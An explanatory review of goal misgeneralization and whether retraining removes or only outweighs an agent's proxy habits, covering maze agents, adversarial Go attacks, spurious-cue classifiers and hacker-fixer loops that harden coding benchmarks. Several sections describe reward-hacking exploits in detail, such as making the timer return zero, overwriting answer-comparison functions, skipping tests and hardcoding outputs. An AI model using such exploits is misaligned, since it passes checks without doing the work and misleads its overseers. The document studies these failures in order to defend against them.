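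These experiments tested whether agents could solve hard mazes, not whether they pursued the wrong goal. The new estimate might help with a mouse whose critic overvalues the corner, since it would count the shortfall between the reward the critic predicted there and the reward the mouse received. But a critic that overvalues states also gives unsolvable levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A maze in which the mouse has never reached the cheese would therefore score zero, however large the shortfall.

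*TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in a level. This term doesn't depend on the agent succeeding. The term is probably less useful for finding displaced cheese, because the maze responds to the mouse's moves in the same way wherever the cheese is.

### Levels the agent solves some of the time

Some researchers have given up estimating regret and select levels that the agent solves only sometimes. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the learnability of the level is

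$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) turned to learnability after checking two regret estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. One estimate did not correlate with learnability. The other correlated weakly, but it varied so much that it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Their algorithm generates 5,000 random levels, measures the agent's success rate in each and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before the search starts again.

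The resulting agents did better than those trained with level replay or ACCEL on the levels each found hardest. Selecting solvable levels by the agent's failure rate, which is close to using its exact regret, worked about as well. This suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret rather than regret as an objective. The same selection method did poorly when Rutherford and colleagues included unsolvable levels, because a failure rate cannot distinguish a level the agent should have solved from an impossible one.

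Learnability gives a maze where the mouse never finds the cheese a score of zero, the same as a maze where the cheese is out of reach. If the mouse comes across the cheese in 5% of attempts, the maze scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, well above the 0.01 of an ordinary maze that the mouse solves 99% of the time. Occasional accidental successes are therefore enough to give a maze a higher score than an ordinary one, provided the algorithm observes them. In 2,000 moves, the default in Rutherford and colleagues' search, the mouse could make about 15 attempts of 128 moves each, with a 54% chance of at least one success.

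Learnability thus works best when a habit has already begun to fail and the agent sometimes does something better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. It also assumes that an attempt either succeeds or fails, which suits the cheese task but not the keys task, where the agent may open some chests and miss others. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns instead, but an agent that opens exactly one chest every time would still score zero because its return would not vary. Learnability also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys and doors, which they attribute to its use of only the final outcome of each attempt.

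### Environments written by language models

In all these methods, the designers decide in advance which features of a level can vary. Language models can write new environments as program code, which could produce variations the designers did not list. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them. One side looks for environments that expose weaknesses in the current policies, and the other writes policies to handle those environments. The system then combines policies into a mixture so that it can solve new environments without getting worse at old ones. In driving, maze and navigation tasks, the environments became steadily more complex.

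Most such work aims for the right difficulty. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards an environment-simulating model when its tasks match the agent's current ability. *RLVE* (2025) generates problems whose answers a program can check, and makes them harder whenever the trained model's accuracy passes 90%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) builds successively harder tasks for language models that use the command line. Two Qwen models trained on these tasks kept improving over long runs and did better than when trained on environments generated by other methods.

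A harder level does not necessarily distinguish the goal from a proxy for it. A maze can have longer corridors and more dead ends while the cheese stays in the corner. Raising the difficulty may also strengthen a proxy. If a language model follows a printed number that always marks the right answer, its accuracy never drops below 90%, so a rule like the one in *RLVE* keeps making the questions harder. As they get harder, the cue would have to fail more often before the model did better by working out the answers itself.

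An adversary rewarded for regret has a reason to create tasks where the cue fails, but only if it can tell that the agent could have done better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret and learnability as two signals for finding tasks that are neither mastered nor impossible. The difference between them matters when an agent has settled on a proxy, because a task the agent always fails but could have solved has high exact regret and zero learnability.

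Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), predicts that generators will produce new tasks, tools and ways of interacting based on an agent's weaknesses. Each new task also needs its own correct reward, whereas in a grid maze a single reward for reaching the cheese works for every layout. In OMNI-EPIC, a system covered in the first survey, a language model writes both the environment and the code that ends an episode. If that code is wrong, the agent may have high regret because it did what the designers wanted.

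## Does retraining on each discovered failure come to an end?

Designers can also search for failing levels by hand. They find a situation where the trained agent fails, add similar situations to its training, retrain it and repeat. If a mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, they train it with cheese in other places. If the mouse then follows a dish that always stands beside the cheese, they also train it with the dish and cheese apart. Designers would not need to foresee every proxy if the failures eventually ran out, but the process would never end if each repair only led the agent to another proxy.

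### How to recognise an end

An agent might have ten faults that each appear in 1% of levels and a thousand that each appear in 0.01%, never two in the same level. Such an agent fails in 20% of levels. Designers will probably find the ten common faults within a few hundred tests, and repairing them halves the failure rate. But any particular rare fault takes about 10,000 tests to find, and if each repair removes only one fault, halving the failure rate again takes 500 repairs. If all the rare faults come from one misunderstanding, however, correcting it could remove them all.

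If repeated retraining is converging, new failures should become rarer, harder to find and different in kind from those already repaired. Rarity alone is weak evidence, because it may depend on how the failures are searched for. If 300 independent attempts of one kind produce no failure, the failure rate for that kind is probably below 1%, but a different kind of search may still find failures easily. Familiar failures are a bad sign even when they are rare, because they suggest that the agent has learned the repaired examples without learning what they have in common.

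*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three standards for programs that play the board game Go, which researchers can also use to decide when to stop retraining. A program is human-robust if no opponent can draw it into game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. It is training-compute-robust if training an opponent to beat it takes a great deal of computation. It is inference-compute-robust if more computation during a game quickly corrects its weaknesses. Researchers can never fully confirm that a program meets the second standard, because they can find an attack that takes little computation but can't prove that none exists.

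### Nine rounds against a Go program

Tseng and colleagues applied these standards to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. This search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In an earlier project with other colleagues, four of the five researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs easily beat it. The opponent won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then capturing the whole ring.

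From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that showed this trick. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, the attacker's win rate rose to 92% with only a slight variation on the old strategy. The attacker's training used 8% as much computation as KataGo's.

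Later repairs followed the same pattern. One attacker needed 1,098 days of work by a single graphics processor (GPU-days) of extra training to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the KataGo of December 2023. The developer then added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%. The next attacker won 75% of games after only 293 GPU-days of extra training. The new failure therefore took less computing to find, though the researchers suspect that the earlier attacker was slow because of its training schedule and bad luck.

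Only one of the new attacks was clearly different in kind. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also automated the loop. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, each version beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers.

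A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits. Training the attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the 28,296 used to train the final KataGo. But 21,681 of KataGo's GPU-days went into the network that existed before the nine rounds, and the attacker's training took about a fifth as much computation as the remaining 6,615.

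The nine rounds made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more. The new attacker won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it, while the original attacker had won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo even at ten million visits. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, as the undefended version beat the final one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

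The loop could have seemed finished several rounds early, because the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on. But the ninth attacker, which had more training, beat those versions too. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, and that those versions of KataGo were no more robust than the last version.

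All nine attackers built a ring, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human player, who can capture the group in the middle, but KataGo seems to have learned the variants one at a time. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games, so KataGo's network design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

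KataGo was rewarded for winning and lost because it misjudged a type of position, so its problem was a weakness rather than a wrong goal. Its opponents also searched for whatever still beat it, whereas a maze doesn't adapt to exploit a mouse's mistakes. Go is therefore a harsher test than most habits will face. The result is still a warning for designers who retrain an agent with the cheese in a few new places, since the agent may learn those places without learning to look for cheese.

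### When one cue replaces another

A repair can also make an agent rely more on a proxy that the designers have not noticed. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) with UrbanCars, a set of images in which a program has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an extra object, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background misleads in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%.

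The researchers then tried to stop the program from relying on these cues. One method resamples the training images so that a labelled cue no longer predicts the type of car. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the usual mix of images and how many percentage points it changes when the cues mislead.

| Training method | Usual accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
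| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Resampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampling by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Resampling by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Resampling by background reduced the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background, but more than tripled the drop caused by a misleading object. The background no longer predicted the car, but the object still matched it 95% of the time, so the object became the best remaining shortcut. Resampling by object instead increased reliance on the background. Resampling by both reduced both drops, but usual accuracy fell to 71.1%, perhaps because images in which both cues mislead are so rare.

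Finding the cues automatically did not solve the problem. Some methods train an ordinary classifier briefly and use its early behaviour to infer which cue it relies on. After one pass through the images, the classifier relied mainly on the background, and after a second pass it relied more on the object. For one such method, EIIL, the number of passes determined which cue's loss it reduced and which it increased. With the classifier from the first pass, the loss was only 4.2 points from a misleading background but 24.7 from a misleading object. With the classifier from the second pass, the background loss was 21.5 points and the object loss was 6.8.

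Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, the method in the last row. It trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on images altered in a different way, for instance by swapping backgrounds or objects. Another component estimates which kind of change a new image contains and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. The method does not need labels for the cues in each image, but designers have to know the number and types of cues in order to alter them.

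Developers may not know which cues a model relies on. Li and colleagues found one such cue in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in which many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made that classifier less dependent on texture but more likely to label watermarked pictures as cartons.

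UrbanCars tests cues in image classification, so it does not show that an agent would swap one goal for another. But the same incentive exists in a maze. If designers scatter the cheese but always leave the dish next to it, following the dish earns as much as seeking the cheese. Designers should therefore vary the known cues separately and also make several fail together. If UrbanCars had a third independent cue that was also right 95% of the time, all three would be wrong together in only one image in 8,000, so designers would probably have to create such cases deliberately.

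### Repairing the tasks that train language models

Developers of language models now run this loop on a large scale. They train coding agents on tasks where automated tests decide the reward, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by reading the expected answers from a file. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports such exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from one benchmark and in 2 of 62 from another. Unlike the coin and cheese experiments, these tasks have a faulty reward, and the repair is to change the tests so that the exploit no longer passes.

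Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the repairs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A hacker, which is a language model, tries to pass the tests without doing the task. A fixer, also a language model, changes the tests to block each exploit. A solver, either another model or a stored reference solution, checks that an honest solution still passes.

The loop worked well on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. One known exploit makes the clock always return zero, so any program appears infinitely fast. Before the repairs, a stronger model from outside the loop succeeded in 76% of its own attacks and 62% of its attempts at publicly known exploits, but both rates were zero from the eighth round on. The hacker inside the loop, which could read the test code, was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after about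 a day.

Here too, the loop can stop while the tests are still flawed. In a version where the hacker could not read the test code and tasks did not share repairs, the hacker found nothing more after two rounds and the loop stopped, but the stronger model could still make the known exploits work in 52% of attempts. In the full KernelBench run, the final tests rejected every honest solution by the stronger model, because the loop had checked its repairs against only one reference solution. After the researchers relaxed two repairs, 98% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

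On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks, the loop reduced the stronger model's success rate only from 39% to 17%. Some of these tasks may be impossible to repair by changing the tests. In one, the agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the tests cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They moved the tests to a separate environment that the agent could not modify, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that was not used in those rounds. The attack columns give its success rate when told to cheat.

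| Rounds of repair | Attacks without the test code | Attacks with the test code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Without the test code, the attacker's success rate fell by about 12 points in the first two rounds but by only one point in the last ten. With the test code, it was still falling by about a point per round at the end. Repeated repair also did better than a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks. When the single repair had to preserve honest solutions, 83.3% of attacks with the test code still succeeded.

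In one task, a single repair was not enough. The hacker disabled a function that compared the agent's answer with the correct one, so the fixer wrote a new function. The hacker found a way to overwrite that one too, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests. The hacker then tried inventing answers for the test cases, skipping tests and ending the program early. After all the repairs, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat when given the test code, but it succeeded in all three against the version with only one repair.

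Blocking exploits in tests does not by itself show how a model will behave after training on those tests. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired tasks while a small language model was training on them. They let the model keep its reward for each discovered exploit and changed the task only for later attempts, so that training would not reward hiding exploits. Over 160 training steps on 256 tasks, the share of attempts that passed without a correct solution fell from 36.9% to 0.06%.

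Repairing each task separately before training hardly helped. It fixed only nine tasks, and exploits made up 37.2% of attempts. When the researchers also copied repairs to similar tasks before training, they fixed 192 tasks and exploits made up only 0.05% of attempts, even though 64 tasks still had loopholes. The separate repairs thus failed mainly because they reached too few tasks. Repairing during training still had an advantage. The resulting model solved 46.7% of new tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 41.7% for the model trained after the broader early repair.

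Some exploits appeared only after the researchers protected the test files. One task asked for a mathematical function but tested it on only two inputs, 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number of the same form, which is wrong for 15. In 32 tasks with similarly limited tests, automatically adding test cases during training reduced exploits from 22.3% to 2.1% of attempts.

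Late repair was much less effective. When Lu and colleagues began repairing the tasks of a model that already exploited loopholes in 88.3% of its training attempts, the rate fell to zero within two steps. But on new tasks with open loopholes, the model still used exploits in 85.7% of attempts. Once a model has learned an exploit, developers may do better to repair the tasks and also return to an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs of such behaviour, and changed the tasks before continuing (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

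### Can a wider search finish the job?

The history of computer security gives reason to doubt that it does. *Position* (2025) describes how researchers defended neural networks against simple attacks by training the networks on those attacks, which led others to develop attacks with several steps. A further defence against those also failed. An attacker needs to find only one route that the defender has not blocked. An agent in training can be like an attacker, because the training algorithm reinforces any exploit the agent happens to find.

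Even a thorough search for exploits before training may miss some. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi language model, used a separate agent to look for exploits in the model's coding tasks. The agent repeatedly found new ones after each round of repairs, and the process continued until it could find none in any task. Exploits were still confirmed during training, though in less than 2% of attempts. The reward for those attempts was cancelled, and they were used to guide further repairs.

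One argument for a wider search is that training attackers takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds with KataGo, it took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that finding attacks with less computation would make this more practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which, without training an attacker, searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent fails. Nobody has yet shown that such a search would protect KataGo against a newly trained opponent.

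Minimax-regret training would end the cycle of retraining if its adversary could reliably find the worst levels. This is realistic when the possible failures are easy to list, like the positions of the cheese in a small maze, but no one can try every possible opponent in Go.

Whether retraining comes to an end also depends on how general each repair is. Moving tests out of an agent's reach blocks every exploit that involves changing the test files, including ones nobody has found. The shared repairs on KernelBench were general in this way, and the final tests for one task consisted largely of protections that the loop had developed on 13 others. Retraining KataGo on a few kinds of ring did not guarantee that it would withstand the next kind. For a habit like heading for the corner, the closest equivalent to moving the tests is to place the cheese independently of the corner in all training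 mazes, instead of adding a maze for each failure.

Outside a fixed set of tasks, new failures may also appear faster than developers can repair them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and flaws were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it stopped changing these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said such exploits become harder to reduce as models advance. When a search stops finding failures, that is therefore good evidence only about the tasks and the model it covered.

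## Does the training remove the habit or only outweigh it?

If a mouse no longer heads for the corner, training may have removed its tendency to go there, or only outweighed it with a stronger tendency to go to the cheese. The mouse does equally well in either case while the cheese is easy to find. If the cheese is far away or missing, a mouse that kept the old tendency will probably return to the corner, while one that lost it has no reason to. Training can also weaken a habit without removing it, so many agents will fall between these two cases.

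### Relapse, relearning and traces

The most direct sign that training has only outweighed a habit is relapse, where the old behaviour comes back after an experimenter changes the situation without further training. The agent must then have kept the habit all along. If the behaviour does not come back, the experimenter has learned only that the changes they tried do not trigger it.

The speed of relearning can reveal a habit that never shows in behaviour. People relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for savings in speech-recognition networks. They trained each network on one language, such as German, and then switched abruptly to another, such as French. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same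 as with scrambled input. Yet the networks relearned their first language 14% faster than networks that had never been trained on it.

A mouse that fetches cheese already knows how to get around walls, so it would learn to go to the corner faster than an untrained mouse even if it had never had the habit. A fair test compares it with a mouse that has the same skills but never had the habit. Plantinga and colleagues made this kind of comparison, using networks first trained on a related language, and the advantage held. Slow relearning is not clear evidence that the habit is gone either, because networks can lose some of their ability to adapt as training goes on.

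Researchers can also look for traces inside the network, for instance by training a simple classifier to read the corner's position from the network's internal activity. But a readable trace need not affect behaviour. A mouse may register where the corner is only because it needs to locate the walls. To test whether a trace affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers of their networks with layers from a network that had never learned the first language, and this removed at least a significant part of the relearning advantage. The original layers therefore held something that helped with relearning, though it may have been a general sensitivity to certain sounds.

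### What maze agents keep from an earlier goal

Brown and Young provide the most detailed evidence on reinforcement learning agents. Each of their mazes is an 8-by-8 grid with one goal object, which is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. They trained one agent on each of the twelve objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covers 108 agents.

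The researchers scored objects by each agent's choices in 276 pairs, then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature to measure how much the agent valued that feature. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether their first goal had a certain feature. Agents whose first goal had the feature valued it much more, even though it played no part in the second stage.

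Earlier values also affected what the agents learned next. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Valuing red already led it to the new goal, so valuing the cross shape added little. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

However, the object from the first stage never appeared as a worthless alternative in these second stages. An agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost nothing, because it never encountered one. The experiment shows that a preference can survive the absence of its object, which is a weaker result than showing that it can survive repeated failure.

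### How the model divides the credit

Brown and Young explain these results with a small mathematical model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value $v$ depends on the values of its features. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a target $T$. If all features carry equal weight, an object's value is simply the sum of its two feature values, and the formula for a stage of training becomes

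$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \phi\cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Here $w$ is the list of feature values, and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The numerator is how far the goal still falls short of the target. A goal has two features, so the denominator is 2 and each feature receives half of the shortfall.

This example uses an illustrative target of 4, and all values start at zero. Brown and Young fitted a target of about 1.4 to their agents.

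| | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second stage, the black cross starts with a value of 2 because the agent already values crosses. The shortfall is 2, so cross and black each gain 1. Red keeps its value because the formula changes it only when the goal is red. The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4, so in a maze with both, the model predicts the agent would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 73% of the time.

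Reversing the order leaves black at 2, cross at 3 and red at 1. If the second goal is a black ring instead, all four features end at 2 whichever object comes first. Brown and Young found this pattern in their agents. Training order often mattered when the two goals shared a feature and had no strong effect when they did not.

Real agents do not weigh features equally. With the weights that Brown and Young fitted, the cross shape would get about 87% of the credit for a black cross and the colour 13%. A conspicuous feature can therefore gain most of the value in the first stage and still have it after the second.

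### When the old target is present but worthless

Decorrelating training would put the old target into the maze and give no reward for it. Brown and Young call such an object a distractor. Let $P_g$ be the probability that the agent takes the goal and $P_d$ the probability that it takes the distractor. With equal weights, their model changes the feature values in proportion to

$$(1-P_g)\,\phi_g - P_d\,\phi_d.$$

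The first term raises the value of the goal's features, and the second lowers the value of the distractor's. Because the second term is multiplied by $P_d$, the distractor's features lose value only while the agent still chooses the distractor. The changes stop once the agent chooses the goal often enough, which for a target of 4 means 98.2% of the time.

Suppose the agent has trained on a red cross, so it values red and cross at 2 each. Its new goal is a black cross, and every maze also contains a red ring that earns no reward. Both objects start with a value of 2 and the agent picks each about 47% of the time, so training lowers the values of red and ring almost as fast as it raises those of black and cross. When training reaches its target, the agent takes the red ring less than 1% of the time. But it still values red at about 1.0, half the original value, and training no longer reduces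 it.

Half of the correction has also gone to the wrong feature, ring, which has dropped from 0 to about −1.0 even though the agent never had a habit of seeking rings. If the worthless object is always a ring, the agent can learn to avoid red rings and still be attracted to a red diamond. Designers can reduce this problem by varying the shape of the worthless red objects.

The model implies these results, but Brown and Young did not measure them directly. They did train more agents with distractors, for a total of 298, and tested whether a model fitted only to agents without distractors could predict the others' choices. The average mismatch between predicted and observed choices was 0.154, compared with 0.190 for a version that ignored all but the last stage of training and 0.366 for a prediction that every outcome was equally likely. The model therefore predicts choices fairly well when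 distractors are present, and earlier goals still mattered in those cases. But this average covers many combinations of goals and distractors, so it cannot confirm that an old preference stops falling halfway.

### What retraining leaves inside a network

Changing only the last layer of an image classifier can improve its behaviour. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. An ordinary network got 98.1% right on average but only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. They then replaced its last layer and trained the new one on a small set of images with all four combinations equally common, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 92.9%.

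The earlier layers were unchanged, so they still computed whatever they had before about backgrounds. The new last layer only gave that information less weight. The earlier layers had also learned to recognise the birds. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds was 94% accurate on the type of bird it classified less well, once the researchers had replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

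The outweighed cue can still cause errors. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining, including on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the network remains susceptible to the misleading cues.

Even training the whole network may at first change little beyond what the model produces. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways of expressing each symbol. They then trained the models further on sequences that used only some of these expressions. The models soon almost stopped producing the others. But for orders of magnitude more training, they still treated a dropped expression in their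 input as equivalent to the ones they used.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time needed to suppress the expressions was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time before the internal representations wore away was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. The models needed the surviving representations to understand their input, much as a person can understand a word they have stopped using, so the representations were not a suppressed urge.

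Later training can also bring back what earlier training suppressed. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which a model had apparently unlearned some content but recovered it after harmless further training. A developer who tests for a habit only once, right after retraining, could miss this kind of relapse.

The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues show two goals competing in one network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 area. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separated, the agent reached the cheese in 71%. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome 82% of the time, and the agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese. Straight-line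 distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps affect the reward. Seeing cheese close by seems to have triggered the agent's pursuit of it.

The researchers then looked for activity inside the network that tracked the cheese's position. At one layer, the network's activity forms 128 grids, called channels, and eleven of them marked where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze, but the agent tended to ignore the edit when that spot was far from its usual route to the corner.

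A signal can therefore influence an agent and still be outweighed by a competing one. Mini and colleagues could strengthen the agent's attraction to the corner by adding a certain pattern of activity, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it. Their results show that an agent can have both goals at once. They did not retrain the agent, so the results don't show whether it would still be drawn to the corner after training with scattered cheese.

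### Extinguished responses that return

Animal experiments have a longer record of testing for relapse. During extinction, when a lever no longer produces food, a rat gradually stops pressing it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews several ways to bring the pressing back:

- In renewal, the experimenter moves the rat to a different place after extinction. Pressing returns if the rat goes back to the box where it first learned to press, and also in a box that is new to it.
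- In spontaneous recovery, pressing returns after some time has passed.
- In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the rat some free food, and it starts pressing again.

In each of these cases, the rat does not have to relearn that pressing works. Bouton concludes that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds an inhibition that depends on the context. The same is true in many other cases where later learning interferes with earlier learning. The earlier learning carries over to new places, while the later learning is more closely tied to the place where the animal learned it.

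Bouton applies this idea to habits. A rat usually presses at first because it wants the food, and pressing becomes a habit only with long practice. If habits follow the general rule, the habit should be more fragile than the original behaviour because the rat learns it second. In one experiment, rats first learned to press in one box and then practised in another until pressing became a habit there. The experimenters then made the food disgusting and tested the rats in both boxes. In the second box, the rats pressed out of habit, whether or not they still wanted the food. In the first box, they pressed less if the food now disgusted them.

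A surprise can have the same effect as a new place. Rats with an established habit became sensitive to the value of their food again after a single session in which the lever gave sugar pellets instead of grain, or the reverse. Even an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test was enough. On this account, breaking a habit means switching control back to goal-directed action, and the habit can return in the old context. Perez and Dickinson instead assume that habit learning erases what the animal knew about the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with such quick recoveries.

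With artificial agents, the order is usually reversed. The agent learns the proxy first and the designers' correction second, so if it followed the same rule, the correction would fail in unfamiliar surroundings. That is a reason to test retrained agents in mazes with new colours or layouts (renewal), and after a few levels in which the old means earns reward again (reinstatement). Spontaneous recovery has no close counterpart, because a network does not change once training stops. The analogy is limited because Bouton attributes the two kinds of control in rats to separate brain circuits, whereas training a network can overwrite the connections that produced the habit.

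### The case for real removal

There is good evidence that training can remove a network's dependence on a cue. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of objects, and the position of the box indicated the right answer. In one experiment, 60% of the training images had the box. The researchers then trained the network further on 2,500 images without boxes, either in the usual way or with a method of their own. The table shows how often the network then gave the right answer. In the last row, the right answer is the one the box indicates.

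| Test images | Usual further training | Lubana and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box indicates the right answer | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After the usual training, the network still followed the box when one was present. As in Brown and Young's second stage, the old cue had been absent rather than misleading, so training didn't penalise following it. After the new method, the box made almost no difference, and the network followed it no more often than chance. The method penalises the network for staying close to its old solution and trains it to represent images similarly whether or not they contain a box. It worked less well with a hundred kinds of objects, and it requires designers to know the cue and have examples of it. A high learning rate also made networks ignore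 the box, but it is likely to distort much else they have learned.

Brown and Young's formula suggests a simpler way to erase the effect of earlier training. Suppose an agent has trained on red crosses alone, and the designers then train it on a mixture of red, black and blue crosses. Applying the formula to the three goals in turn until the values settle gives cross a value of 3 and each colour a value of 1. An agent trained on the mixture from the start ends at the same values, so the first stage leaves no preference for red. If the designers leave red crosses out of the mixture, red keeps its value of 2. The old goal therefore has to remain in training for its extra value to disappear. Brown and Young did not train agents on such mixtures, and a real network may not follow the formula this closely.

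An agent trained from scratch on decorrelated data never has a chance to form the habit, so there is none to remove. The nearest evidence in animals comes from experiments that Bouton describes, in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever while a tone sounded. Rats rewarded during every tone developed a habit. Rats rewarded during only half of the tones kept adjusting their pressing to the value of the food, although both groups had the same number of rewarded tones. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats developed a habit under both reward schedules.

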